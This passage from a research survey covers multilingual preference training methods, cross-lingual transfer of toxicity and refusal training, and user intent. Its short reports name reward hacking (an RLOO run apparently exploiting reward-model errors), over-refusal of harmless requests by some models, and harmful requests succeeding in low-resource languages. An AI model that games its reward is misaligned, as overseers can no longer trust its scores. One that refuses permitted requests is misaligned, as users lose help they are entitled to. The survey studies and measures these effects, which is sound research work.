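The online method was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). The model in training writes k answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and RLOO compares each score with the average of the others. Dang and colleagues used k = 2, which makes the update

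$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_1 - R_2)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big]$$

where R is an answer's score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The bracket has the same form as in the DPO gradient, with one answer going up and the other down. But the answers are always fresh ones from the current model, and the size of the step depends on the gap between their scores. DPO uses only the order.

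GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model with the original on 200 open-ended prompts per language. It could declare a tie, so a model can win less than half the time and still be better than the original. These are the averages over all 23 languages:

| Training prompts | DPO wins / losses (%) | Difference | RLOO wins / losses (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | 43.3 / 40.6 | 2.7 | 46.4 / 38.9 | 7.5 |
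| 5 languages, 50,000 | 43.8 / 39.1 | 4.7 | 54.4 / 35.8 | 18.6 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | 47.0 / 37.1 | 9.9 | 54.0 / 38.0 | 16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | 50.2 / 39.0 | 11.2 | 53.4 / 37.0 | 16.4 |

Training on English alone helped a little in the other 22 languages, where DPO won 42.9% of comparisons with the original model and lost 40.9%, while RLOO won 46.3% and lost 39.3%. With five training languages, RLOO did as well in the 18 languages it had not trained on as it did overall, winning 54.9% and losing 35.5%. DPO barely improved in those languages, winning 43.3% and losing 39.5%. Most of DPO's gains came when the training data covered all 23 languages, and the larger dataset added a little more. The gains were still uneven across languages, and the DPO model trained on 230,000 prompts lost to the original in Spanish by 50.0% to 39.5%.

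The paper also concludes that DPO is more prone to interference between languages, because its English win rate fell from 52.0% to 44.5% when the 50,000 prompts covered 23 languages instead of one. But the English test set had only 200 prompts, so the drop could be due to chance.

### Is online training better?

RLOO beat DPO on every mixture, but the two methods learned from different data. DPO trained on off-policy answers from the Command models, while RLOO trained on Aya's own answers. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of online training from the benefit of on-policy data.

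The DPO labels were also less informative outside English, where they mostly marked which answer was a translation. The reward model ranked the translated answer as worse 91% of the time. Training on these labels should teach the model to avoid translationese, as intended, but it teaches less about what makes an answer helpful. Language imbalance driven rewarding does the reverse, always treating the translated answer as the chosen one. RLOO didn't have this problem because neither of its answers was a translation.

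On a summarisation test, the best RLOO model won 70.7% of comparisons with the original model, and the best DPO model won 56.7%. Some of DPO's gain over the original may come from length, since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers and the DPO model's outputs averaged 234 tokens, compared with 138 for the original. RLOO's lead over DPO probably doesn't come from length, because the RLOO model's summaries were shorter than DPO's, averaging 171 tokens.

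In a direct comparison of the English-only models on English prompts, DPO beat RLOO 46.5% to 37.5%. On the largest mixture, RLOO got much worse after half a pass through the data, and the table above uses its best checkpoint. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and more languages and prompts would give it more chances to find them.

Zhang and colleagues blame a similar problem for the opposite result in their CroCo study, where online DPO did worse than offline DPO in Danish. In their account, an online model keeps producing answers that suit the reward model's biases and then trains on them, while a fixed dataset introduces those biases only once. However, Dang and colleagues also used a separate reward model, and online training still did better. *Voxtral* (2025) also reports using a separate reward model to train a speech model,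 and finding online DPO more effective than offline DPO.

A more likely explanation is that CroCo's offline pairs were much better. They were already on-policy, and each paired the best of 64 answers with a much worse one, so there was less to gain from sampling new answers. CroCo's Danish comparison also used benchmark tasks, on which preference training makes little difference. In Dang and colleagues' study, average accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test was 48.2% before training, 48.5% after DPO and 48.0% after RLOO. CroCo's difference of about 0.6 points in one language is therefore weak evidence against a large difference in open-ended answers across 23 languages.

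Wenbo Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes much of the advantage of repeated rounds of DPO to their explicit preference model. Zhang's offline method learns such a model first, and performs about as well as iterative DPO with 42% less training time. But Dang and colleagues' offline pairs were already labelled by a reward model, so the use of a reward model can't by itself explain why RLOO did better. For now, online training looks like the better choice when the only pairs available come from other models, but nobody has shown that it beats training on good on-policy pairs across many languages.

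### Losses for uneven data

Other researchers kept the data fixed and changed the loss. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, start from the fact that tokenisers split some languages into more pieces than others. An answer's log probability is a sum over tokens, so the same gap between two answers may mean a strong preference in one language and a weak one in another. Their loss has no reference model and adds the ratio of the two log probabilities:

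$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,(\log P_w - \log P_l) + \alpha\,\frac{\log P_w}{\log P_l}\right)$$

Here P_w and P_l are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and rejected outputs, β is 0.1 and α is 2. Pokharel and colleagues describe the ratio as a measure of confidence that grows as the model comes to favour the chosen output. But log probabilities are negative, so the ratio in the published formula shrinks instead.

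If the chosen and rejected outputs both start with a log probability of −60 and the chosen one rises to −50, the first term rises from 0 to 1 and the second falls from 2 to 1.67. The sum still rises, so training still favours the chosen output, but more weakly. If both start at −10 and the chosen one rises to −8, the first term gains 0.2 and the second loses 0.4, so the loss increases as the chosen output becomes more likely. This happens whenever the rejected output's log probability is above −α/β, which is −20 here. Short translations could easily be above that.

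The ratio also makes training loss a poor basis for comparing CAPO with DPO. When two outputs are equally likely, the ratio adds 2 to the quantity inside σ, which gives a loss of 0.13, whereas DPO starts at 0.69. The paper discusses CAPO's lower training loss as a sign of stability, but the lower loss is partly a result of this added term.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and only 800 pairs, 100 for each of eight languages. In each pair, the chosen output was a machine translation that a person had corrected, and the rejected output was the uncorrected version. On conversations in seven languages, GPT-4 Turbo gave CAPO an average of 7.40 out of 10, compared with 7.09 for DPO and 7.03 for the original model. CAPO was also 16% better than DPO at ranking pairs correctly. However, that measure compares the outputs' raw probabilities, which CAPO trains directly, whereas DPO trains the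 change from a reference model. On summaries, CAPO won at least 56% of comparisons with DPO in four languages, but each language had just 50 articles. CAPO may help, but its developers' explanation of why is probably wrong.

*Language Chain in Alignment* proposes cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation (CRPO), which uses English answers to guide training in another language. For each Korean prompt, say, the training data has four answers, in this order of preference:

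1. the good answer in Korean
2. the good answer in English
3. the bad answer in Korean
4. the bad answer in English

The loss combines imitation of the first answer with a weighted DPO loss on all six pairs that the four answers make:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - 0.2\sum_{i \succ j}\Delta_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j|\left(\frac{1}{\log(1+d_{ij})} - \frac{1}{\log(2+d_{ij})}\right)$$

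Here s is an answer's implicit reward, and d is how many places apart two answers are when ranked by the model's implicit rewards. The gains G are fixed at 9, 7, 5 and 4. With base-2 logarithms and the four answers in the right order, the weight is 0.74 both for preferring the good Korean answer to the good English one and for preferring the good English answer to the bad Korean one. The first comparison favours Korean and the second favours English, which stops the model from learning that Korean is always better. Preferring the good Korean answer to the bad Korean one has a weight of 0.52.

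The team trained three models on 3,000 translated pairs per language. The table gives length-controlled win rates for two of them against versions trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. A GPT-5 model judged the comparisons. The DPO runs also included the imitation term.

| Model and method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 60.2 | 59.2 | 65.0 | 46.2 | 34.8 |
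| Llama-3-8B, CRPO | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 55.7 | 56.0 | 51.5 | 28.0 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B, CRPO | 62.8 | 66.8 | 62.9 | 50.8 | 48.7 |

DPO made both models worse in Swahili and Bengali, their two weakest languages. CRPO prevented most of the damage, but with the older Llama-2-7B it also fell below 50% in both languages. The learning rate may have contributed, because it was 16 times the one Dang and colleagues used for DPO, and large updates are riskier for a model that is weak in a language.

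CRPO also raised the log-likelihood of chosen answers on held-out data, while DPO left it mostly unchanged. With equal weight on all six pairs, the model tended to drift into English. The exact ranking order mattered less. Ranking the bad target-language answer above the good English one lowered Llama-3-8B's win rate by about 2 to 3 points in four languages but raised it from 62.2% to 67.1% in Swahili.

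### Choosing a language for each question

CRPO relies on English answers being a good guide, whereas Guo and colleagues let the best language vary with the question. In one of their examples, the model was asked in Japanese where the fashion house Ferragamo has its flagship store. It answered Rome in Japanese and in English, but correctly answered Florence in French.

Their method, language-routed policy optimisation (LRPO), is not a pairwise loss. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. LRPO has the model write some of those answers in other languages, with probabilities

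$$p(\ell\mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{A_{t,\ell} + B_{g,\ell}}{\tau}\right)$$

where A holds a value for each topic t and language ℓ, B does the same for each region g (and drops out if the question has no region), and τ controls how evenly LRPO spreads its choices. Languages whose answers earn high rewards on a topic gain probability as training goes on.

The reward is the answer's similarity to a reference answer from HelpSteer3 or CARE. Even exact translations get different similarity scores depending on the pair of languages, so LRPO corrects for this:

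$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer is in language } \ell]\cdot\big(s - \lambda(\mu_{\ell,\ell'} - \mu)\big)$$

Here s is the raw similarity, ℓ′ is the language of the reference answer, and μ with subscripts is the average similarity of true translations between the two languages. μ without subscripts is the average over all language pairs, and λ sets the strength of the correction. An answer in the wrong language scores zero.

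On Qwen2.5-1.5B, LRPO averaged 32.2 over five benchmarks, compared with 30.4 for GRPO, 29.3 for DPO and 28.6 for the original model. The maths score rose most, from 24.9 to 38.3. On the other two models, LRPO led GRPO by only 0.1 and 0.2 points. LRPO's lead on Qwen also depended on a short round of supervised fine-tuning that taught the model to answer in a requested language. Without it, LRPO scored 30.44 and GRPO 30.42. A fixed rule that used English for three quarters of the answers scored 31.9, so learning which language to use added little to the average.

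### Supervised fine-tuning before DPO

Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, tested DPO with and without supervised fine-tuning on models that teach ten African languages to English speakers. They used dictionary entries to generate lessons and questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the chosen answers, and small Llama and Gemma models wrote the rejected ones. The scores below are ChrF++, which measures how many character sequences and words an answer shares with a reference answer:

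| Training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 26.8 |
| DPO only | 25.9 | 28.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 28.5 | 34.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 30.0 | 35.9 |

DPO alone did little, but it added 1.5 to 1.9 points after supervised fine-tuning. Belay and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches preferences but can't supply missing knowledge of a language. Another possible reason is that Gemini's answers were very different from anything the untrained models would write, and fine-tuning on Gemini's dialogues narrowed the gap. An answer would also score higher on ChrF++ for sounding like the reference, whether or not it teaches well. The fully trained models did score higher with a GPT-5.2 judge, rising from 58.5 to 69.9 and from 59.9 to 65.9, but the paper gives no judge scores for either kind of training alone.

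DPO improved the results for Swahili here but worsened them in the CRPO experiments. The tutors explain Swahili in English, which is easier for these models than writing fluent Swahili.

### Which languages transfer to others

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, ran the broadest comparison of training languages, with nine models and eleven languages. It didn't involve preferences. The models solved generated puzzles in areas such as arithmetic, logic and geometry, and a program checked the answers, so the reward was equally reliable in every language. In the runs below, the models also earned a reward for reasoning in English, whatever the language of the prompt. The figures are average gains in percentage points on puzzles of the kinds used in training:

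| Training prompts | English | French | Swahili | Italian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 17.3 | 22.1 | 23.5 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 24.6 | 18.6 | 25.8 | 25.4 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.3 | 32.2 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| All 11 languages | 23.8 | 23.2 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 26.6 |

None of the runs trained on Italian or Korean, yet results in both languages improved by at least 20 points. English was often not the best training language. Training on Spanish gave better results in French, Italian and Korean. Swahili improved most when the model trained on Swahili data alone, and less when Swahili made up one-eleventh of a mixed dataset.

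Dang and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of languages transfers better than training on English alone, but their gains depended far more on which languages were chosen. Much of what a model learns from puzzles, such as how to solve them and how to format the answer, is probably the same in every language, whereas fluency and tone differ between languages. A reward model may also judge fluency and tone less reliably in some languages than in others.

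Some large losses do not show in the averages. The post-trained Qwen3 models became much worse at unfamiliar tasks containing English text after training on Swahili or Telugu, though not when tested in the training language. On hard maths, Qwen3-4B lost an average of 15.7 points in the training language and 20.7 in others. Training on English prompts avoided most of this damage. Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not use a KL penalty, though one might have limited the losses.

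### Checks on a trained model

A language identifier should count answers in the wrong language separately from bad answers. Dang and colleagues told their judge that a good answer should be in the requested language, so a model can win by getting the language right even if its content is no better. Their largest RLOO model beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct 89% of the time in Korean and 87% in Japanese, but only 37.5% in English. Llama-3's tendency to answer Japanese prompts in the wrong language probably explains part of that gap. Guo and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in one of their tests by giving correct answers in the wrong language a separate label.

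Response length should be checked within each language, because token counts aren't comparable between languages. Reporting ordinary and length-controlled win rates side by side also helps show whether gains come from longer answers. In the five target languages, CRPO's two rates never differ by more than 1.8 points, so its gains there are unlikely to come from length. The gap can be much wider in English, where Mistral-7B trained for Korean with CRPO had an ordinary win rate of 64.4% but a length-controlled one of 57.4%.

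The quality of the judge is harder to establish. Dang and colleagues' reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of answer pairs on average, and on 84.4% in Turkish. But both judges are automatic, and they compared answers from Command and Command R+. If both gave translations lower scores, they would agree often without being good judges of anything else. Guo and colleagues found 93.5% agreement between their judge and human annotators, but on short factual questions with a reference answer. For open-ended answers, developers need speakers of each language to rate a sample.

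Finally, the tests should include English and tasks unlike the training data. DPO lowered Aya's English maths score from 48.0% to 45.6%, a drop that is within chance but should still be monitored. In the CRPO experiments, Mistral-7B trained for Chinese had a length-controlled English win rate of 50.6% with CRPO and 61.3% with DPO, so CRPO was better for Chinese but lost almost all of the improvement in English.

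## Carrying safety training from English to other languages

Most safety training is in English, and how well it carries over to other languages depends partly on its goal. English-only DPO that trains a model not to write toxic text, such as insults and threats, reduces such text in many languages. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime, has carried over less reliably, although recent results make the difference look smaller than it first did.

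### Toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a non-toxic continuation of a prompt as the chosen output and a toxic one as the rejected output. They tested the models in 17 languages on about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. The models generated 25 short continuations of each prompt, and an automatic classifier scored them.

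The first two columns below show how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under another language model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. The last column measures diversity as the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Model | Toxic before (%) | Toxic after (%) | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
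| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.83 → 0.81 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Aya 23, 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.78 → 0.66 |

Toxicity fell less in the larger models, but their size may not be the reason. The team trained every parameter of the two smallest models, but only small add-on modules called adapters, with less than 2% of the parameters, for the other four. The smaller BLOOM model also stayed more toxic when the team trained it with adapters than when it trained every parameter.

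Perplexity rose in every model. Some of the increase is unavoidable because many of the prompts are already toxic, and a polite continuation is less predictable than a toxic one. Diversity fell most in Aya 23.

### Neurons shared between languages

Li and colleagues explain the transfer by looking at individual neurons in mGPT. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a vector to the model's internal state x:

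$$\text{contribution of neuron } j = f(k_j\cdot x)\,v_j$$

The key vector k determines what the neuron responds to, and the value vector v determines which tokens it makes more likely. The function f turns the match between k and x into an activation, which sets the size of the neuron's contribution.

To find neurons involved in toxicity, the team trained a classifier on English comments and picked the 100 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the direction it had learned. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Several promoted words on one theme, such as sex, in many languages. The 36 neurons also responded to toxic prompts in many languages, and English DPO reduced their average activation in every one of those languages.

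To test whether these neurons cause toxic text, the team then lowered the neurons' activations directly in the original model. Average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the 36 neurons are only about one in 5,500 of the model's neurons.

This experiment shows that suppressing the neurons is enough to reduce toxicity, but DPO may work mainly in other ways. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) describes a more direct test that set the toxic neurons in models without DPO training to their post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. Li and colleagues also found no clear toxic theme for at least 12 of their 36 neurons. Shared neurons are therefore probably only part of the explanation.

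If the same account is right, the languages that benefit most should be those whose sentences produce internal states similar to those of their English translations. A neuron's activation depends on the internal state x, so if a Spanish sentence and its English translation produce similar states, they activate similar neurons, and a change learned in English should also affect Spanish. The researchers measure this similarity with sentence retrieval. For each sentence in another language, they find the English sentence in a set with the most similar internal state and check whether it is the correct translation.

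In mGPT, retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.78 in three other models. Retrieval accuracy could help developers predict where English training will work, but the correlation doesn't establish the cause. The languages with the smallest improvements in mGPT (Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech) also had the least pretraining data, and the amount of data could affect both measures.

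### Refusals after English-only DPO

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise what the person is asking for, and this is harder in a language it handles poorly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and concludes that safety training in English doesn't transfer reliably. In one 2023 study it cites, harmful requests to GPT-4 succeeded up to 79% of the time in low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% in high-resource ones.

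Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested directly whether English-only DPO can teach refusals in 12 European languages. They started from Llama 3.1 models that other developers had edited to stop them refusing. In each training pair, the chosen output was a refusal and the rejected one was a harmful answer. These are the percentages of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully:

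| Training pairs | 8B, all languages | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, all languages | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| English only (2,889) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| All 12 languages (34,668) | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The team concludes that English-only training is insufficient. The results support this for the 70B model, which still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian after that training. The multilingual set was 12 times as large as the English one, but size probably isn't the whole explanation. After training on 17,334 pairs in six high-resource languages, the 70B model answered 5.2% of harmful requests in lower-resource languages.

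With the 8B model, English-only training gave slightly lower rates than multilingual training. But the model often stopped answering in the user's language. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

Refusals therefore transferred quite well between these European languages. The editing may have left behind some of what the models had learned about harmful requests, which would make the transfer easier. The toxicity results cover only high- and medium-resource languages because of the classifier Li and colleagues used, while some of the worst refusal failures are in languages such as Swahili. Part of the apparent difference between the two tasks may come from the languages tested.

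### Matching the English reward gap

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, proposed using a model's behaviour in English as a target for other languages. Their method, multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), measures how much more probable the model finds a refusal than a harmful answer:

$$G = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

Here y_w is the refusal and y_l is the harmful answer. This reward gap, like SimPO's loss, uses the average log probability per token and doesn't need a reference model.

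The researchers measured the gap on 100 questions in six languages, and how often the model failed to refuse, counting irrelevant replies as failures. In English, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average gap of 1.58 and a failure rate of 9%. Since e^1.58 is about 4.9, a typical token of the refusal was nearly five times as probable as one of the harmful answer. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, a ratio of about 1.05, so the model barely favoured the refusal, and the failure rate was 57%.

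MPO trains the model to bring the gap in another language, G_t, towards the gap for the same question in English, G_en:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = (\beta G_t - G_{\text{en}})^2 + \|h_{\text{en}} - h_{\text{en,ref}}\|^2$$

The frozen reference model supplies G_en, so the target doesn't change during training. With β = 1, the first term for a Swahili pair with the average gaps is (0.05 − 1.58)² ≈ 2.34. If training widens the Swahili gap to 1, the term falls to 0.34. It reaches zero at 1.58 and rises again beyond that, so the loss discourages a larger gap. As in DPO, the term depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it doesn't prevent likelihood displacement.

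The second term is meant to protect English by penalising any difference between the model's internal state at the end of the English prompt, h_en, and the reference model's. In practice it seems to have protected other languages more. Removing it lowered the English score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, only from 7.25 to 7.19. The Japanese score dropped from 5.26 to 4.41 and the Bengali score from 4.11 to 3.46.

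### DPO and MPO on the same pairs

Zhao and colleagues compared MPO with other methods on 700 pairs. They took 100 harmful English prompts, used the model's own refusals as the chosen answers and harmful answers from an existing dataset as the rejected ones, and translated the prompts and answers into six languages with Google Translate. MPO's loss requires a refusal and a harmful answer in every target language, although Lemofouet and colleagues suggest that MPO avoids the need for such pairs.

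The test was MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated from English. These are average failure rates over English, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 11.0 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 14.7 | 10.6 | 36.0 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 8.8 | 36.2 |
| MPO | 6.0 | 6.8 | 30.3 |

DPO more than halved Llama 3.1's average, but almost all of the improvement was in languages other than Swahili, where the rate only fell from 37.8% to 37.1%. MPO reduced the Swahili rate to 10.8%. Gemma 2 already refused most requests, and DPO's effect on it was small enough to be chance. Qwen2.5 still failed on 92% of Swahili requests after MPO, partly because it often wrote something unrelated to the question.

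MPO's advantage was larger with worse pairs. One test used pairs made by language imbalance driven rewarding, in which the model translates its own English answers. With these pairs, DPO with an added log-likelihood term raised Llama 3.1's failure rate to 80% in Bengali and 81% in Swahili, compared with 9% and 11% for MPO. DPO seems much more vulnerable than MPO to poor translations in this test.

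However, MPO's gains may not depend on matching the English gap question by question. The team also tried replacing G_en with one fixed number for every pair. A target of 0.1 raised Llama 3.1's failure rate to 56.9%, while 1.0 lowered it to 7.2%. With 1.58, the average English gap, the failure rate was 5.1%, slightly better than MPO's 6.0%, and the average MT-Bench score was 5.17, slightly below MPO's 5.25. The paper describes the gains from this fixed target as limited, but its results show little benefit from using a separate target for each question.

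The combination of a fixed target and length normalisation may matter more. IPO, which has a fixed target but no length normalisation, had a failure rate of 19.1%. SimPO, which normalises for length but has no upper target, had a rate of 23.0%. Removing length normalisation from MPO raised its rate to 45.1%.

### Six languages and translated prompts

In all three models, larger reward gaps generally went with fewer refusal failures. But each model had only six data points, and a model's proficiency in a language could affect both measures. The experiments with fixed targets changed the gap directly, so they are better evidence that widening it improves refusals, but they used only Llama 3.1.

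Using translated prompts also limits which harms a test covers. Native speakers can make MultiJail's wording natural, but the requests still describe harms that its English-language authors thought of. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compared translated requests with versions that mentioned local groups, institutions and events. When the rest of the wording was the same, models failed about equally often on both, but fewer than half of the failures were on the same underlying requests. A translated test can therefore give a reasonable estimate of the overall failure rate and still miss many of the problems that matter in a particular place.

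### Tests on newer models

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, compared DPO and MPO again, training on four languages and testing on ten. They also counted invalid replies as failures. Swahili has a large effect on their averages, so the table also gives the averages without it:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, all | Qwen3-8B, no Swahili | Llama 3 8B, all | Llama 3 8B, no Swahili |
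|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 13.5 | 21.2 | 15.8 |
| DPO | 19.5 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| MPO | 12.4 | 5.8 | 11.8 | 11.5 |

MPO's safety advantage over DPO depends on the model and the language. MPO was clearly better on Qwen3. On Llama 3, DPO was better overall and much better in languages other than Swahili, but its failure rate in Swahili was 53.3%, compared with MPO's 14.9%. DPO also did more damage to Llama 3's general ability, lowering its score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2% to 41.5%, compared with 47.9% after MPO.

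Qin and colleagues' own method needs no preference pairs. It trains the model to imitate how it behaves when it is also given the English version of the request and an instruction to reason in English. This reduced Llama 3's failure rate to 2–3%, depending on the variant. The failure rate counts invalid replies as well as unsafe ones. With one variant, Qwen3 still failed on 63.8% of Swahili requests, but only 6.7% of its replies were unsafe, while 57.1% were invalid.

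Researchers have also looked for parts of the model that control refusals in several languages, much as Li and colleagues did for toxicity. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) focuses on individual neurons and *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) on pathways through the network. The pathway method cut failure rates on MultiJail from 49.5% to 10.8% in one lower-resource language and from 37.8% to 5.7% in another. The starting rates match Llama 3.1's in Bengali and Swahili, where MPO lowered them to 12.4% and 10.8%.

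Neuwinger and colleagues tested newer open models on harmful requests in up to 60 languages, counting only unsafe answers as failures. They also measured how often the models refused similar but harmless requests:

| Model | Unsafe answers, English (%) | Unsafe answers, translated (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
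| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

Models are therefore no longer always less safe outside English. Olmo 3.1 looks perfectly safe in English but not in translation, while Llama 3.3 is less safe in English. GPT-OSS-20B very rarely gives unsafe answers but refuses nearly a third of the harmless requests. Its true refusal rate for harmless requests may be lower, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

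The MPO experiments didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, although training a model to prefer refusals could easily increase them. Neuwinger and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning had this effect and that DPO could partly reverse it. They fine-tuned models on refusals and helpful answers in many languages, then applied DPO to pairs sampled from the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning reduced Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe answers from 15.9% to 1.7%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 4.5% to 14.1%. DPO lowered those refusals to 5.3%, while unsafe answers rose slightly to 2.0%. DPO was less successful with Olmo-3-7B, whose refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after fine-tuning and fell to 19.8% after DPO.

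Fine-tuning also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics problems from 84.0% to 67.9%, and DPO raised it only to 68.5%. The safety gains were almost as large in languages outside the training set as in those it covered.

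## Training a model to answer what the user meant

User intent is what a person wants from a request, including what the wording leaves unsaid. Suppose someone pastes in a cover letter and writes "make this shorter". The literal instruction is to use fewer words, but the unstated goal is probably to get an interview, so a good answer keeps the relevant experience and cuts the padding. The person may also have lasting preferences, such as British spelling, that apply to most of their requests. A prompt contains the instruction and often hints at the goal, but it seldom includes lasting preferences.

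The term "user intent" became common in this field after OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. OpenAI aimed to align models with both explicit intentions, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding harm. The people who compared the answers had usually not written the prompts, so their labels recorded a guess at what the user meant.

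OpenAI now uses the term in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an earlier explanation, describes a chain of command in which models follow the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The October 2026 version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts faithfulness to human intent first. Within OpenAI's limits, models should serve what people value, and instructions are normally the best evidence of what that is.

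### Why ordinary DPO averages over intents

Suppose 60% of the people who send a certain prompt mean A and 40% mean B, and each group picks the answer that fits its meaning 95% of the time. If the data doesn't record who meant what, A wins this share of the comparisons:

$$0.6\times 0.95 + 0.4\times 0.05 = 0.59$$

With enough data, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(margin) equals that share. The table shows the resulting margins with and without the intent in the prompt.

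| What the prompt contains | A wins | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | 59% | log(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36 |
| The request, and that the user means A | 95% | log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 |
| The request, and that the user means B | 5% | log(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.94 |

With β = 0.1, even the margin of 0.36 multiplies the odds of A against B by about 38. People who meant B would therefore rarely get the answer they wanted unless the reference model strongly favoured B.

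The same 59% could also come from a population with no hidden groups. Everyone might slightly prefer A, or 18% of people might firmly prefer A while the rest have no preference but must choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies how to tell lasting differences between people apart from such forced choices. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that disagreement can come from an underspecified task as well as from legitimate differences in preference, so developers shouldn't treat it all as labelling noise.

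Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the model that learns from it. Examples include what the user meant and who the labeller is. They prove that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to such data ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO ranks answers the same way.

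This can give odd results when there are more than two answers. Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and labellers compare every pair equally often:

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of users prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first. The top-scoring answer therefore depends on which other answers the developers included. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts the choice of answers, along with the instructions to annotators, as part of "ballot design".

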